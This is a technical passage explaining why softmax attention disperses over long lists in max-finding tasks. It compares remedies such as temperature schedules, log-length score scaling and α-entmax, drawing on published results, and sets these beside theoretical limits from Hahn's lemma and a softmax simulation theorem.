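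Max retrieval is harder on a long list than Max-of-K with random integers. In a long Max-of-K list, the largest integer usually appears more than once, and all its copies support the same answer. In max retrieval, the items just below the maximum have unrelated labels, and the gaps between the largest values shrink in proportion to 1/n, as the last column shows.

In a simple model of how attention spreads over n items, the score is s times the priority, and the rivals' exponentials add up to an average of about n/s times the winner's. At s = 100, this ratio averages about 0.15 for 16 items and 10 for 1,024. To keep it constant, s would have to grow in proportion to n, or 64-fold between those lengths. The MLP could make the score rise more steeply near a priority of 1, but with any fixed, finite slope the ratio would still grow in proportion to n.

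Veličković and colleagues also asked Gemma 2B for the maximum of number sequences of increasing length and measured the entropy of attention in its first layer. They present the results as evidence of dispersion in a full language model. This evidence is weaker than the small model's accuracy, because a head that always averages over the whole list also has higher entropy on longer lists, and these heads may not have been selecting the maximum.

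### Wrong order and spread-out attention

A head can fail on a long list in two ways, dispersion and misranking. In misranking, a smaller item gets a higher attention score than the maximum, and lowering the temperature can't correct the order.

Take a list of 16 in which the maximum and its closest rival score 10.0 and 9.9, in one order or the other, and the remaining 14 items score 7:

| Temperature | Weight on the maximum if it scores 10.0 | Weight on the maximum if it scores 9.9 |
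| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 0.005% |

When the maximum scores highest, lowering the temperature always helps. When it has the second-highest score, a moderate reduction still helps by taking attention away from the 14 low scorers, but at temperatures below about 0.5, attention shifts from the maximum to the item that outscores it.

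Longer lists also make misranking more common. Suppose a head's scoring errors are as large as the effect of a 0.001 change in an item's priority. On average, a list of 16 has about 0.015 other items within 0.001 of the maximum, while a list of 1,024 has about one. An error too small to matter in training could then swap the top two items in many of the longer lists.

The published accuracies don't separate the two kinds of failure. Measuring how often the maximum gets the highest score at each list length would separate them. It would also give the accuracy the same head could reach with hard attention, not counting cases where a wrong item happens to have the same label as the maximum.

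### Temperature that depends on entropy

Veličković and colleagues tried to sharpen the trained head without changing its weights. Their method first computes the attention weights at temperature 1 and measures their entropy H. If H is at most 0.5, attention is already concentrated and the weights stay as they are. Otherwise, the method multiplies the scores by

−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴

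or by 1 if the polynomial is smaller than that, and applies softmax again. At an entropy of 2, for example, the multiplier is 2.1, which means a temperature of 0.48.

The researchers derived the polynomial from lists that the head misranked. For each list, they tried temperatures from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1 and recorded the one that put the most weight on the largest item. They left out correctly ranked lists because the best temperature for those is always zero. The resulting rule is a compromise that sharpens attention only as far as helps when the head has the order wrong.

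Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The gains are small because the multiplier never exceeds about 2.4, far less than the 64-fold increase in the simple model above. With the published coefficients, it also drops back to 1, which means no correction, once entropy reaches about 5.9, the entropy of attention spread evenly over 380 items.

The same rule did not work well when the researchers added it to an already trained Gemma 2B and tested it on CLRS-Text, a benchmark in which models carry out thirty algorithms in text. Numbers in CLRS-Text often span several tokens, so a head should not aim to put all its attention on one token. Fine-tuning Gemma with the rule in place improved results on nearly all the algorithms. The exceptions included heapsort and bubble sort, whose texts are longer than those used to fit the polynomial.

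### Scores that grow with the logarithm of the length

A simpler rule multiplies every score by c · ln n, for a constant c. The critical scale for crowded rivals at a gap of Δ is (ln n)/Δ, so c must be above 1/Δ. The leaked mass is then less than n^(1 − cΔ), which shrinks as the list grows. If c is below 1/Δ, the maximum's weight still falls toward zero as a crowded list grows, only more slowly. For example, with c = 1 and a gap of 0.9, a single maximum's weight falls from 39% among 100 items to 24% among 100,000.

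The dispersion lemma doesn't rule this out, because the spread is no longer fixed. If δ is the spread before scaling, the upper limit on a weight becomes n^(cδ)/n, which doesn't shrink as n grows when cδ is at least 1.

Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with several alternatives on the same max-retrieval task in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*. Their version, based on Nakanishi's Scalable-Softmax, multiplies the scores by 1 + β · ln n and learns β during training. It reached 74.7% at 1,024 items, compared with 54.4% for their own run of ordinary softmax. Because ln n grows only 2.5-fold from 16 to 1,024 items, the shrinking gaps should still lower accuracy on longer lists.

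Training at a low fixed temperature also helped. Dividing the scores by 0.1 instead of the usual square root of the head dimension (about 11.3 here) raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 60.2%, and dividing by 0.0004 raised it to 71.4%.

Larger query and key matrices could widen the spread of the scores just as a lower temperature does, but the choice of temperature still affects training. It changes how sharp attention is at the start and how large the matrices must become to sharpen it. A model that starts with a low temperature can reach a wide spread with small weights. The spread stays the same at every length, though, so the dispersion lemma still applies.

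Vasylenko and colleagues also list YaRN and SWAN, two methods for helping language models handle longer texts, as methods that scale attention scores. YaRN also changes the rotary embeddings, so an improvement from YaRN doesn't show how much the scaling contributes.

### Sparse alternatives to softmax

Softmax gives every token some weight, so enough low-scoring tokens can always outweigh the winner. α-entmax, a family of functions that can replace softmax, gives exactly zero to tokens whose scores are too low. For α above 1, the weight on a token with score s is

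weight = max(0, (α − 1) · s − T)^(1/(α − 1))

where T is the threshold that makes the weights add up to 1. As α approaches 1, the function approaches softmax. At α = 2, the weight is simply the amount by which the score exceeds T.

On the list 1, 3, 0, 2, with scores equal to the integers, the threshold at α = 2 is 2, so the 3 gets all the weight and the other items get exactly 0. At α = 1.5, the 3 gets 83% of the weight, the 2 gets 17%, and the 1 and 0 get nothing. Softmax gives the 3 only 64%.

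The score gap needed for perfect selection doesn't depend on the list's length. If the largest item has all the weight, its term (α − 1) · s − T must equal 1. An item whose score is Δ lower then has the term 1 − (α − 1) · Δ, which is zero or less when Δ is at least 1/(α − 1). At α = 1.5, a gap of 2 therefore gives every other item zero weight, however many there are.

With a smaller gap, the winner has to share its attention, but its weight never falls below ((α − 1) · Δ)^(1/(α − 1)). The table shows the weight on a single 63 when all other items are 62 and the step is 1.236:

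| List length | Softmax | Softmax, scores × ln n | Entmax, α = 1.5 | Entmax, α = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% | 65% | 78% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 75% | 48% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.34% | 84% | 41% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.0034% | 94% | 38% | 100% |

At α = 1.5, the 63's weight levels off at about 38%. With ideal copying, the model would still answer 62 for the three longer lists, because the 62s together get more than half the attention. Avoiding dispersion therefore doesn't guarantee the right answer.

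The most direct way to make attention sparse is to keep only the K highest scores and apply softmax to those. At K = 1 this is hard attention, which gives the scores no gradient to learn from. The table compares accuracy on max retrieval, as reported by Vasylenko and colleagues:

| Method | 16 items | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 99.2% | 86.7% | 54.4% | 24.1% |
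| Softmax trained at temperature 0.1 | 99.5% | 89.6% | 60.2% | 28.5% |
| Softmax trained at temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scores scaled with ln n | 99.4% | 92.3% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Two highest scores only | 99.4% | 91.3% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 89.9% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 95.2% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Adaptive entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.6% | 96.0% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

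A larger α makes attention sharper, but too large a value reduces accuracy. At α = 64, accuracy at 1,024 items fell back to 64.6%. The researchers explain that attention can collapse onto a single item, which leaves no gradient to correct a wrong choice.

The adaptive version keeps α at 1.5 and multiplies the scores by 1 + β · (ln n)^γ, where the model computes β from the query token. In the best run, γ was 3, so (ln n)^γ grows almost 16-fold from 16 to 1,024 items, which is closer to the 64-fold increase needed to offset the shrinking gaps. With γ set to 4, it grows 39-fold, but accuracy fell to 73.6%, so getting closer to the 64-fold increase isn't the only thing that matters.

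These comparisons favour methods with more settings to tune. For their synthetic tasks, Vasylenko and colleagues report the best model from three seeds and several learning rates, and choose the checkpoint by its accuracy on lists longer than those in training. The 85.9% is also the best result from four values of γ. A difference of a few points between two rows may mean little, but ordinary softmax is more than 30 points behind the best method at 1,024 items.

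Sparsity also helped with sorting. Two-layer models trained on lists of up to 64 tokens were tested on longer ones, and a list counted as correct only if it was sorted without mistakes. At 128 tokens, ordinary softmax and scaling with ln n both got 0% right, while entmax got 99.3% and the adaptive version 100%. At 256 tokens, the two sparse methods got 57.8% and 79.7%, and at 512 every method failed. Half the heads in these models used ALiBi's distance penalty and the other half had no position encoding. Softmax sorted better when no head had position encoding, so the comparison exaggerates its weakness.

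In small language models, scaling mattered more than sparsity. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested them on finding a passkey in 16,000 tokens of filler. Ordinary softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time and plain entmax 1.2%. Scaling the scores with ln n raised softmax's success rate to 75.2%, and adaptive entmax reached 97.4%. On a harder version of the test with 8,000 tokens, even adaptive entmax found the answer only 25.4% of the time.

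No single growth rate seems to suit every head. In another experiment, the researchers let each head of a 120-million-parameter language model learn a separate scale for every position. A formula of the adaptive type explained only 17% of the variation in those scales. In a list-copying task, the adaptive model learned a negative γ in every head, which spread attention out more as the list grew.

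These methods concentrate attention without changing the order of the scores on a given list, so they cannot correct a misranked list. However, a model trained with one of them may learn to rank items better, which could explain part of the improvement in the table.

### Hahn's lemma

A limit closely related to dispersion comes from Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Yang and colleagues state the lemma with four assumptions. The model uses ordinary soft attention, the number and values of its parameters don't depend on the list's length, its position embeddings stay within fixed limits, and the operations at each position are Lipschitz-continuous, which means that they can enlarge a small difference only by a fixed factor. Changing one input token then changes any output by at most a constant divided by n. (The output at the changed token's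 own position is an exception, since a residual connection carries the change there directly.)

For a single head, this follows from the dispersion lemma. Suppose the changed token has the value v and weight w before the change, and v′ and w′ after it. Let A be the weighted average of all the other tokens' values, which stays the same because their scores relative to one another don't change. The head's output goes from (1 − w)A + wv to (1 − w′)A + w′v′, and the difference is

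w(v − A) − w′(v′ − A)

If no value is larger than v_max in size, the output changes by at most 2(w + w′) · v_max. The weights w and w′ are each at most exp(δ/τ)/n, so the change is at most 4 · exp(δ/τ) · v_max/n. In deeper models, the later layers are Lipschitz continuous, so they can't enlarge this change by a factor that grows with n.

One task Hahn discusses is a simple version of finding an extreme value, in which the model must accept a string if it consists only of 1s. A hard-attention head can do this at any length by attending to a 0 if there is one. Under soft attention and the other three assumptions, replacing one 1 with a 0 changes the output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

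A shrinking difference becomes a problem when another component needs its inputs to be a fixed distance apart, or when rounding removes the difference. With exact arithmetic, a model could still accept when the output is exactly zero and reject when it is even slightly above. According to Yang and colleagues, Chiang and Cholak built a soft-attention transformer of this kind that decides whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

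Hard attention has limits too. Hahn proves that no single hard-attention transformer can decide, for inputs of every length, whether the number of 1s is even. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make its heads attend to those bits, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the rest. But the correct answer changes whenever any one bit changes. Max-finding avoids this problem because one item can determine the answer.

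### When softmax can simulate hard attention

Yang and colleagues prove that softmax can closely approximate any transformer with averaging hard attention if the temperature is allowed to fall as the list grows. Let γ now be the smallest difference between the highest attention score and the next-highest score that isn't tied with it, across all lists of length n and all the model's heads. A finite vocabulary allows only finitely many lists of length n, so γ is above zero.

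The proof keeps the model's parameters and replaces hard attention with softmax at temperature τ. If the inputs to a layer are off by at most ε, the outputs are off by at most

K · x · (n · exp(−γ/τ) + x · ε/τ)

Here K is a constant, and x is the largest entry in the model's input vectors or 1, whichever is larger. The term n · exp(−γ/τ) is the leak in the layer itself, and x · ε/τ is the error carried over from the previous layer. Lowering the temperature τ reduces the leak but increases the carried-over error, because small errors in the queries and keys are also divided by τ.

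The leak shrinks exponentially as 1/τ grows, while the inherited error grows only in proportion to it. A low enough temperature therefore makes the leaks small enough to withstand the magnification in later layers. The theorem says that 1/τ needs to grow no faster than

(1/γ) · ln(n · x/γ)

up to a constant factor, to keep the final error within any tolerance that shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n. The constant grows exponentially with the number of layers.

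For a single Max-of-K head, γ is the step between neighbouring integers and doesn't depend on n, so the scale needs to grow only with ln n.

The theorem may seem to contradict the dispersion results, but they make different assumptions:

| Result | What stays fixed as the list grows | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispersion lemma | Score spread and temperature | Every weight shrinks like 1/n |
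| Finite-vocabulary theorem | Vocabulary, parameters and temperature | The spread has a limit, so every weight shrinks towards zero |
| Hahn's lemma | Parameters, temperature and the range of position embeddings, with Lipschitz-continuous operations | One token's influence on the other positions shrinks like 1/n |
| Simulation theorem | Parameters, but not temperature | Softmax stays close to averaging hard attention |

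Lowering the temperature τ as n grows widens the effective spread δ/τ, so the dispersion results no longer imply that the weight on a single largest item must approach zero. If many tokens tie for the maximum, each one's weight still shrinks, but averaging hard attention would also split the attention among them.

Yang and colleagues describe three other ways around Hahn's lemma. Position embeddings that grow with n can widen the score gaps without changing the temperature. Rounding can restore a fixed distance between outputs, but the rounding network may have to grow with the list. Layer normalisation in its original form isn't Lipschitz-continuous. It turns the vector (1/n, −1/n) into (1, −1) at every n, so a difference that shrank as the list grew becomes constant.

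The simulation theorem assumes that the hard-attention model already gives the right answer. If that model misranked the items, softmax would reproduce the error. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find suitable weights or a suitable temperature.

It also doesn't directly cover max retrieval, where priorities can be any number between 0 and 1. Two priorities can be arbitrarily close, so there is no smallest nonzero gap between them, even for lists of a fixed length. The dispersion argument still applies, because it only requires the inputs to be bounded. A designer can choose a temperature schedule that works on most lists of a given length, but no finite scale works on all of them.
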